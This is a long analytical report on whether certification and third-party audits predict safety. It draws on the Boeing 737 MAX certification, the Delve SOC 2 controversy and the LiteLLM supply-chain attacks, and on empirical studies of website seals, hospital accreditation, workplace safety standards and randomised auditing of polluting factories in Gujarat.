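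Boeing also put the probability of an aircraft being in the conditions where it considered the failure hazardous at one in a thousand. The system itself could then have a failure probability as high as 10^-4, because 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7. The review team noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

Boeing also relied on the pilots when it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would undo each before the next. When a Boeing engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought not, except that pilots fighting it could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". For the vanes, Boeing analysed only what seemed the worst case, a very unlikely one in which one vane fails completely and the other gives false readings. It did not examine all the cockpit effects of a false reading from one vane,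 which was much more likely.

After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In the NTSB's announcement, its chairman said that the pilots had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the FAA's guidance had given manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for simultaneous alerts.

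### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished vane to a Lion Air MAX. The vane gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention switching off the power.

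The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the repair shop that had rebuilt the vane, partly because of almost ten years of record-keeping failures.

Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions within days, but did not mention MCAS by name. In December the FAA estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, a vane on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

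Some commentators blamed the pilots and the airlines' maintenance. The first Lion Air crew to face the fault did survive it, but they had a third person who could think while the other two flew, and none of them had learned from the manual that MCAS existed.

### Was the MAX compliant?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that "a compliant aircraft that proved unsafe" showed that the regulatory system was broken. The committee relied on Boeing and the FAA for the claim that the aircraft was compliant. Nine days before the second crash, Boeing wrote to the FAA that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance" in how it developed MCAS, including the decisions to remove MCAS from the manual and not to repeat the failure analysis. A draft FAA review had reached the same conclusion in February.

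After the second crash, Boeing said it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which had proved inaccurate. The committee replied that Boeing had its own simulator result. In May 2019, the FAA's acting head accepted that MCAS should have been designated as safety-critical. His successor said the agency should assess each aircraft as a whole, not item by item.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international review team, which had no party ties, agreed with the report's main technical criticisms. The review team also wrote that as aircraft become more complex, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety", because nobody can write rules for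 every situation.

The team was less sure than the committee that the MAX had complied. It could not work out how Boeing had met the current autopilot standard, and Boeing had not assessed MCAS against a standard on equipment that pilots use. Boeing also had to show in a test that pilots could recover after the stabilizer moved the wrong way for three seconds. It used a rate of 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total, although MCAS could move the stabilizer about 0.8 degrees in that time. If these doubts are justified, enforcing the existing rules more strictly might have exposed some of the problems.

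In one respect, most of the aircraft clearly did not match their certificate. The approved design included an alert that warned pilots when the two vanes' readings differed. More than 80% of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft, lacked a working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. The FAA said that its safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to supply it once it was part of the approved design.

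The committee's conclusion is strongest for the assumption about pilots' reactions, which came from the FAA's own guidance. A manufacturer could follow that guidance exactly and still misjudge how pilots would react.

### Correct software and the DO-178 record

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in a way modelled on aviation. It repeats the claim that nobody has ever attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, the standard for aircraft software. This can be true even though software pushed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into the ground.

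DO-178 requires developers to trace each requirement through the code and the tests to show that the software does what its requirements say. MCAS met its requirements by lowering the nose when a vane reported a steep angle, even when the vane was wrong. A programmer could have checked every line of the code against those requirements without finding a mistake, because the mistake was in the requirements. These come from an earlier stage with its own guidelines, ARP4754A. Boeing had agreed to follow the guidelines, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found numerous instances where its process fell short. For example, Boeing recorded its assumptions separately from the requirements and had no obvious way to check that the assumptions still held when the design changed.

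MCAS did not meet the broader requirements that Boeing had also written, including that it must "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". Software can meet all its detailed requirements without achieving their purpose.

The alert for disagreeing vanes had a more ordinary software fault, which made it work only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing blamed its supplier, although it had tested the software itself in 2015 and missed the fault. The alert did not push the nose down, so its fault does not refute the DO-178 claim, but a missing warning can still make an accident more likely.

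The claim resembles Visa's statement that no breached company had been compliant at the time, but it is better evidence because accident investigators publish detailed reports and would be able to identify a coding error that caused a crash. They have apparently never found one, which suggests that DO-178 is very good at making software match its requirements.

Levy and Perl go further, saying the standard requires proof that a system will work "under all foreseeable conditions". A faulty vane was foreseeable, since a Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to one. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator choose the conditions an AI system must handle and the highest acceptable failure rate, and that a statistical test then estimate whether the system stays within that rate. If the regulator left out an important condition, the system could still be dangerous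 even if the test was accurate.

### Civil aviation's safety record

The MAX crashes stand out partly because airliners so rarely crash. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. (In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.) The review credited certification with a major part in this safety record. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control must also have contributed, and the accident rate alone cannot show how much each did.

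Certification probably works as well as it does because accidents lead to changes in both the aircraft and the rules. After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabilizer as safety issues, and Boeing changed MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors. A separate board of safety and flight-test experts evaluated the redesign. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, about 20 months after grounding it.

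The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems. It also stops the FAA from delegating certain decisions about critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA introduced some of the changes through regulations in 2024. It required aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, as the review team had recommended, and updated its standard for analysing system failures, five years after the team had criticised the delay in doing so.

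## Delve, LiteLLM and the market for SOC 2 reports

The security audits that software companies show their customers are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare them. In March 2026 an anonymous writer published an analysis of 494 leaked audit reports from customers of Delve, an American startup that sells compliance software. The writer alleged that the reports were nearly identical and that Delve had written the auditors' conclusions in advance, which Delve denied. Within a week LiteLLM, an AI software company whose certifications had come through Delve, was distributing malware that stole its users' passwords and keys. Whether Delve's reports were genuine is a separate question from whether a genuine report would have kept the malware out, though many people connected the two events.

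### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accounting firm examines a company's security controls, such as its rules for who can see customer data, and gives an opinion on them. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but large businesses often refuse to buy software from a company without one. People call a company that has a report "SOC 2 certified", although the accounting firm issues an opinion, not a certificate.

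A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Suppose a company's rule is to close the accounts of employees who leave. For a Type I report the auditor reads the rule, and for a Type II report the auditor also picks some people who left and checks whether the company closed their accounts. Type II is better evidence, though the period it covers is over by the time a customer sees the report.

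In *Delve*, the post that started the dispute, DeepDelver (2026) explains who is supposed to write each part of a SOC 2 report. The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that this information is accurate. The auditor designs the tests, records the results and writes the overall opinion. Unlike the payment-card standard, which has hundreds of fixed requirements, SOC 2 sets broad criteria and lets the company choose the controls that meet them. A report can therefore be entirely accurate but omit a danger that none of the listed controls addresses. The auditor also lists any tests that a control failed, so two companies with equally favourable opinions can have quite different test results.

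The company being examined chooses and pays its auditor, as shops and chip makers do with theirs. Experiments in other industries suggest that this makes auditors more lenient. Many companies also pay for software from Delve or a rival such as Vanta to help them collect evidence and prepare documents. The auditor has to reach its own conclusions, so neither the company nor its software supplier may write them.

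### The leaked drafts

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. The company went through Y Combinator, which invests in startups and trains their founders, and raised $32 million in July 2025 in a round led by Insight Partners. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days instead of months.

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. A few days later, Kaushik wrote to customers that the allegations were false and their reports were valid. But he confirmed the leak, blamed it on human error, and said the spreadsheet had contained links to draft audit reports. An employee of one customer then investigated with people at several other customers and published the results under the name DeepDelver.

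The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. DeepDelver searched them for sentences from the section in which each company is supposed to describe its own security. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 reports, and another, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. Some customers' draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favourable opinion before the customers had supplied a description of their company, a network diagram or a signature.

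All 259 Type II reports also stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had suffered no security incidents, lost no customers and made no significant changes to its key staff. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. If each company independently had a 99% chance of going through the period without a significant staff change, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, which still seems generous for startups, the probability falls below one in 500 billion. Somebody almost certainly copied these results from a template.

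DeepDelver also described using Delve's platform, which offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks. The customer only had to accept them. A public "trust page" listed the customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. DeepDelver's employer accepted policies it knew were untrue and said nothing when software passed them on to a prospective client. DeepDelver has a motive to blame Delve, but is also admitting something embarrassing, which makes the account of the product more believable.

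### Delve's defence

Delve answered the post on 20 March. According to TechInformed, Delve said that it did not conduct audits or issue "fake" reports, that only independent licensed auditors issued the final reports and opinions, and that customers could bring their own auditor. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve expected the reports to overlap because, it said, most compliance software lets customers adopt a fixed set of controls. Delve called its templates "starting points only" that customers had to revise.

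This reasonably explains the lists of controls, since hundreds of small software companies renting servers from the same few providers probably do need much the same protections. It explains the test results much less convincingly, because an auditor cannot know whether a control worked until they have seen evidence from the company. Even an honest compliance supplier would make the auditor's work less independent by filling in a favourable result first.

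The best argument for Delve is that the leaked documents were drafts. An auditor could in principle have received one, done the tests properly and corrected anything wrong. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms signed the template without doing this, and that some of the supposedly American firms were Indian companies with little more than a US postal address. The leak is strong evidence of how Delve prepared reports but weaker evidence of what the auditors did next. Comparing each draft with the signed version and the auditor's working papers would settle most of the dispute.

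Delve's later statement is known mainly through a summary, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Delve's founders alleged that a malicious actor had bought access to the platform to take internal data. They also said Delve had halted all automation that interacted with audits and was rebuilding its network of auditors. An innocent company under suspicion might well make the same changes, so they are not an admission. How the documents got out is irrelevant to whether the auditors checked anything.

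### The malware in March

LiteLLM makes software that lets developers use more than a hundred language models through a single interface, so its users' computers often hold valuable keys to AI services and cloud accounts. The company advertised certifications for SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, an international security standard. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that both came through Delve, but this does not show that LiteLLM's own reports were false.

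On 24 March, the day Delve offered its customers free repeat audits, attackers uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the infected versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. It is unclear how many of the more than 2,500 organisations lost credentials.

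LiteLLM believed that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically on its code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used credentials stolen through it to publish under LiteLLM's name. An auditor would normally count regular scanning in a company's favour, so an honest report might have listed the tool the attackers came through as one of LiteLLM's protections.

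No source shows that the alleged fabrication caused the attack. A genuine audit could have helped if LiteLLM had listed the right controls, such as keeping the scanner away from the credentials for publishing software, and the auditor had found them missing. But SOC 2 did not require LiteLLM to list that control, and few companies probably would have. Preparing for a genuine audit might also have made the staff more careful. A company that clicks through ready-made evidence loses this benefit and misleads its customers.

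The report was also of little use to many of the people at risk. LiteLLM offered it on request to enterprise customers, but the malware was in a package that anyone could download for free. Developers who installed that package with the usual command during those 40 minutes may never have heard of SOC 2. The company's cloud service and official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were unaffected.

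### What happened to Delve and its customers

LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would recertify with Vanta's help. Its chief executive, Dholakia, wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was also looking for independent auditors to verify its compliance. Sacra wrote in its investment research piece *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* that other Delve customers had to redo their certifications too, and it expected established suppliers such as Vanta to benefit.

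Y Combinator removed Delve from its company directory around 3 April. A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, quotes Kocalar confirming that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways". It also reports that Insight Partners deleted its posts about investing in Delve, then restored the main one. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reproduces what it describes as a leaked message from Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, explaining that founders in the programme must be able to trust one another.

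The break is weak evidence about the audits, because Delve faced a second accusation and Tan's reported message would fit either dispute. DeepDelver had recognised one of Delve's products as a copy of software by another Y Combinator startup, although one of Delve's founders had said on a call that Delve built it "from the ground up". Delve replied that the code was open source under a licence that permits commercial use. That reply may be correct without excusing the founder's claim.

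These penalties came from customers and business partners. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations about the reports, and the AICPA does not appear to have published a finding.

### A second attack after a new report

LiteLLM's new SOC 2 Type II report was ready on 8 September. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that an independent auditor validated it. On 21 October, attackers again published an infected version of LiteLLM. Nobody has suggested that the new report was fabricated, so the second attack is better evidence of how much a genuine report protects users.

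*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written for the company, traces the attack. On 27 May somebody accidentally published the master key to an experimental system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys they needed to cancel, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service where the company keeps its code. The token gave the attacker full control of every project there, with no further identity check.

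The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and tried to change the release system so that it would fetch code from a malicious source. LiteLLM's restrictions on who could approve changes blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to get more fixes out quickly, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

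| | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Probably credentials stolen through Trivy | A key exposed in May and never cancelled |
| How they published the malware | Directly to PyPI, bypassing the release system | Through LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About two hours |
| LiteLLM's SOC 2 report | Arranged through Delve | New report prepared with Vanta |

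The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded the infected package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

The key had been exposed for more than three months when the new report appeared. LiteLLM's announcement doesn't give the audit's scope or period, so the audit may not have covered the experimental system. If it did, an auditor who read the record of the May incident would have seen that staff had responded promptly and knew which keys to cancel. The auditor would have had to check each key separately to discover that one still worked. The weaker approval rule was introduced after the report, so no audit finished by September could have caught it.

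After March, LiteLLM also built a new release system with isolated stages and began signing its Docker images so that users could check their origin. In October, LiteLLM reported that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A valid signature showed that a release came through the official system, so it did not protect users once the attacker controlled that system.

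One company's experience cannot show that SOC 2 fails in general. LiteLLM was an attractive target, and the new controls may have stopped other attackers whom nobody noticed. The approval restrictions also forced this attacker to take a more conspicuous route. But an honest report was evidently not enough to prevent the same kind of harm, so it is doubtful that a more honest report in March would have been enough. After the October attack, LiteLLM cancelled its old credentials and changed how it signs releases. By 23 November it had also brought in Trail of Bits, a firm that examines software for security flaws, and it announced that more fixes were coming.

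### Why a weak report still sells

Companies usually want a SOC 2 report because a customer has asked for one. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the compliance company Scytale sent an illuminated truck around New York during a technology conference. Its message to startups was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they did not have it. A seller in that position is losing money every week, so it values a quick report more than a thorough one.

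The demand also spreads from company to company. In Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre*, the writer and podcaster Patrick McKenzie calls such schemes "intentionally viral". A company that wants to pass its own audit has to show that it checks its suppliers, and the easiest way is to ask each of them for a SOC 2 report. A large bank can use these requests to push hundreds of small suppliers to improve their security without inspecting any of them. But the bank's auditor may only check that the reports are on file. The employee who collects these long technical documents then has little reason to read them, and can still prove after a breach that the bank asked for them.

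DeepDelver found that quite a few large buyers never opened the report and simply ticked a box. They missed most of its information, since the failed tests appear only in the details, and learned only that the seller had passed. Delve had told DeepDelver that none of its customers had ever failed an audit. If that was true, buyers could not use a pass to tell Delve's secure customers from its insecure ones.

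When buyers cannot tell a careful report from a careless one, sellers compete on speed and price. Delve told DeepDelver's employer that it would need about 10 hours of work, where others needed hundreds. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $13,000 and said several times that it would lose money if it went any lower. When the customer mentioned a competitor, the price fell to $6,000, including ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. That price would have covered at most $30 an hour for the test, even if everything else had been free. DeepDelver says that the test never took place and that Delve called an automated scan sufficient. The customer had good reason to be suspicious of the offer, but it signed because it wanted the report quickly.

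Some buyers do check the evidence behind a report. Several of the customer's prospective clients sent questionnaires or asked for the penetration test report, which did not exist, and the customer lost deals while it tried to do the missing work. A poor report can therefore cost a seller money if enough buyers ask for that evidence.

RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a firm with its own interest in the market, compares SOC 2 auditors to the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after approving Enron's misleading accounts. The conflict of interest is similar, but bad security audits are probably harder to expose. A company with false accounts eventually runs out of money, whereas one with poor security may go years without a noticeable breach and receive a clean report each year.

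## What certificates predict across many organisations

People know about Target, the Nimrod and LiteLLM because something went wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry into a certified company that had an uneventful year, so a list of failures cannot show how often certified organisations fail. As with the payment-card breaches, finding that out requires comparing certified firms with uncertified ones and counting the firms where nothing went wrong.

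Even a full count is hard to interpret, because firms usually choose whether to get certified. If careful firms are more likely to seek certification, certified firms will be safer on average even if certification changes nothing. This may not matter to a customer who only wants to know which of two suppliers is likely to be safer, but it matters a great deal to a government considering compulsory certification, because careless firms would then get certificates too.

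### Website seals that attracted worse sites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked TRUSTe's members against about half a million of the most popular websites. To find out how the sites behaved, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

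By these ratings, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones. About 1.7 in every thousand trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 3.8 in every thousand untrustworthy sites. The seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness is therefore about 0.45, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, as in insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy may be the most likely to claim. A dubious website has a lot to gain from looking respectable, and the seal was easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites told it about themselves. In ten years it had revoked two certificates, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. One certified site promised free gifts, and an email address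 given to it received 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. Both claims may well be true, but they describe the certification process, and Edelman was measuring what the sites did to their visitors.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal did not cover. TRUSTe's rules for the privacy seal neither limited how many emails a site could send nor forbade spyware. Edelman replies that ordinary users take a seal as a sign of good behaviour in general. He is probably right, but then the fault lies partly in how people read the seal. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The size of the gap also depends on which sites are compared. Among all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January 2006, popular or not,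 3.4% were untrustworthy by his figures. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant when he compared only sites that had email forms or offered downloads.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter requirements than TRUSTe's. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of its 287 sites in the sample, three (about 1%) were untrustworthy. If its members had been no better than other sites, the expected number would have been about seven, and chance alone would have produced three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was that its members were less trustworthy than other sites. The seal was probably better than TRUSTe's, but its value is uncertain. It was also slow to issue, and the scheme later closed to new applicants.

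Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to learn that a seal is worthless, which would explain why sites still pay for it. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by their later behaviour, and their good reputation may have carried over to the sites certified after them.

### Accredited hospitals

To be paid by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, an American hospital must either be accredited by an approved private organisation or pass a review by a state agency, as Crist explains. Lam and colleagues compared the two groups of hospitals in the *BMJ* in 2018, using the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited.

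According to Healthcare Dive, 10.2% of patients with common medical conditions died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed ones. For surgery, the rate was 2.4% at both types of hospital. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reports slightly fewer readmissions at accredited hospitals but no association between accreditation and lower mortality.

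Four fewer deaths per thousand patients would be a worthwhile benefit if accreditation caused them. But Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to be accredited and that people expect them to have better outcomes (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). That should have widened the gap in favour of accredited hospitals whether or not accreditation helped, yet the gap was still very small.

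The study's results are evidence only about what private accreditation adds to a state review, because every hospital in the study had passed one or the other. They cannot show that inspecting hospitals is useless, since they could have looked the same even if both kinds of inspection had prevented thousands of deaths.

*Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* (Porter) reports that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor, issued a formal rebuttal blaming flaws in the study's methods. Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, cites a count of 170 published statistical studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. A count like this gives a study of one ward the same weight as a study of 4,400 hospitals, and researchers who find no benefit may have more trouble getting published. Pellegrini also argues that researchers should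 measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, but many patients probably assume that accreditation is designed to improve survival.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. It required companies to have certain procedures but set no limit on injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether it reduced injuries by combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the US government's injury figures for individual workplaces.

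The researchers found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To separate this selection from the certificate's effect, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the numbers changed over time. Suppose that injuries fall from 10 a year to 7.2 at the certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches. Without the certificate, the certified workplaces would presumably have reached 9 as well, so the estimated effect is the drop from 9 to 7.2, or 20%. The researchers estimated the same percentage reduction from the real data.

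BSI, which certifies companies, calls this result conclusive proof and says the research focused on about 300 certified establishments. "Conclusive" is too strong, because matching on past records cannot detect when a company has hired a new manager who cares about safety. That manager may apply for the certificate and also make changes that would have cut injuries without it. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, makes a more modest claim that is enough for a customer choosing a supplier, which is that the certificate indicates a safer workplace whether selection or the standard is responsible.

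In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared severe accidents at 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with those at 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the risk at the adopting workplaces was already 14% lower than at the matched workplaces. Three years after certification it was 15% lower, so there was almost no further improvement, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

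The standard may still have had an effect. A company may spend two years or more repairing machines and training staff to pass, so its safety would improve before it was certified. Dyreborg and colleagues mention this possibility but cannot distinguish it from careful companies being keener to apply. Either way, certified workplaces were safer than similar uncertified ones, as in the American study.

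*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. The certified companies had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per thousand employees, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was higher, at 0.59 per thousand employees against 0.05 at the uncertified companies, and this difference was significant.

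It is unlikely that the certificate was killing people. The researchers found that companies in dangerous industries were likelier to get certified, and the figures above do not adjust for industry. An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison:

| | Accidents per 1,000 staff, certified | Accidents per 1,000 staff, uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | 8 | 10 |
| Offices | 1 | 1.25 |
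| All, if builders employ 80% of certified staff and 20% of uncertified staff | 6.6 | 3 |

Within each industry, certified companies are 20% safer than uncertified ones, but they look more than twice as dangerous when all industries are combined. The Spanish and American findings may therefore be compatible. Companies in dangerous industries may seek certification more often, and so may the safer companies within each industry.

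Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government, certifies organisations for a few basic protections against hacking. Its promoters say that certified organisations make far fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But organisations that apply may already have been careful, so measuring the effect of certification would require comparing their claims with those of similar uncertified organisations, both before and after certification.

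### Why the results differ

Whether a certificate attracts better or worse organisations probably depends on how much a bad one has to change to get it. The owner of a website full of spyware could get TRUSTe's seal by filling in forms and paying a fee, so the seal appealed most to owners who had trouble earning trust in other ways. A factory that wants OHSAS 18001 has to set up procedures and keep them running, which is much less work if it is already well run.

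The studies also differ in how closely the outcome matches the standard. Researchers studying OHSAS 18001 counted injuries, which the standard directly addresses. Edelman counted spam and spyware, although the seal he studied was about privacy policies. Hospital death rates are in between, since they depend on accreditors' rules but also on many things that no inspector checks. As one would expect, the results are roughly weaker the further the outcome is from the standard, though three subjects are too few to establish this pattern.

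In all of these studies, the organisations had chosen their certificates. Vendors also choose their assurance level under Common Criteria, where researchers found that products at higher levels had less severe known flaws, but not fewer. The cleanest remedy for this self-selection is random assignment.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections that the authorities had assigned at random. *OSHA Inspections* (2012), a summary of their research, reports that injury rates fell by 9.4% at inspected companies compared with uninspected ones. The cost of injuries, in medical expenses and lost wages, fell by 26%, or about $350,000 per company on average. The researchers found no evidence that compliance had cost the companies anything. Because the companies did not choose to be inspected, the difference cannot be due to managers who cared more about safety. But these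 inspectors worked for the government and could penalise a company, which a private auditor cannot do. The result shows that outside inspections can make workplaces safer, but not whether audits that companies buy for themselves would do so.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to change how auditors were chosen and paid. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report the results to the factory and the regulator.

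The system's rules were strict. Each audit team needed four people with suitable degrees, could take on at most 15 factories a year and had to renew its licence every two years. An auditor could not stay with one factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose the licence for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Delve's price similarly left too little money for the penetration test it included. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly read them.

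The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
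- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements from the same place shortly afterwards.

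Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance and could have run cleaner that day, which might explain some of the gap, but not why so many of the auditors' readings fell in that narrow range. The auditors apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

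For all pollutants together, the figures were as follows. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

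The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. The last row is P(pass if unsafe), the number that people seldom know. The shop with planted faults gave a rough idea of it for six scanning services, and here it is for a whole market of auditors. Under the old rules, a passing reading could multiply the odds that the factory was within the limit by at most about 1.5. Under the new ones it could multiply them by up to about 7. (These are rough figures, because pollution changes from day to day and errors in opposite directions cancel out.)

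Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

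Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the factories they could. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules also accounted for much of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

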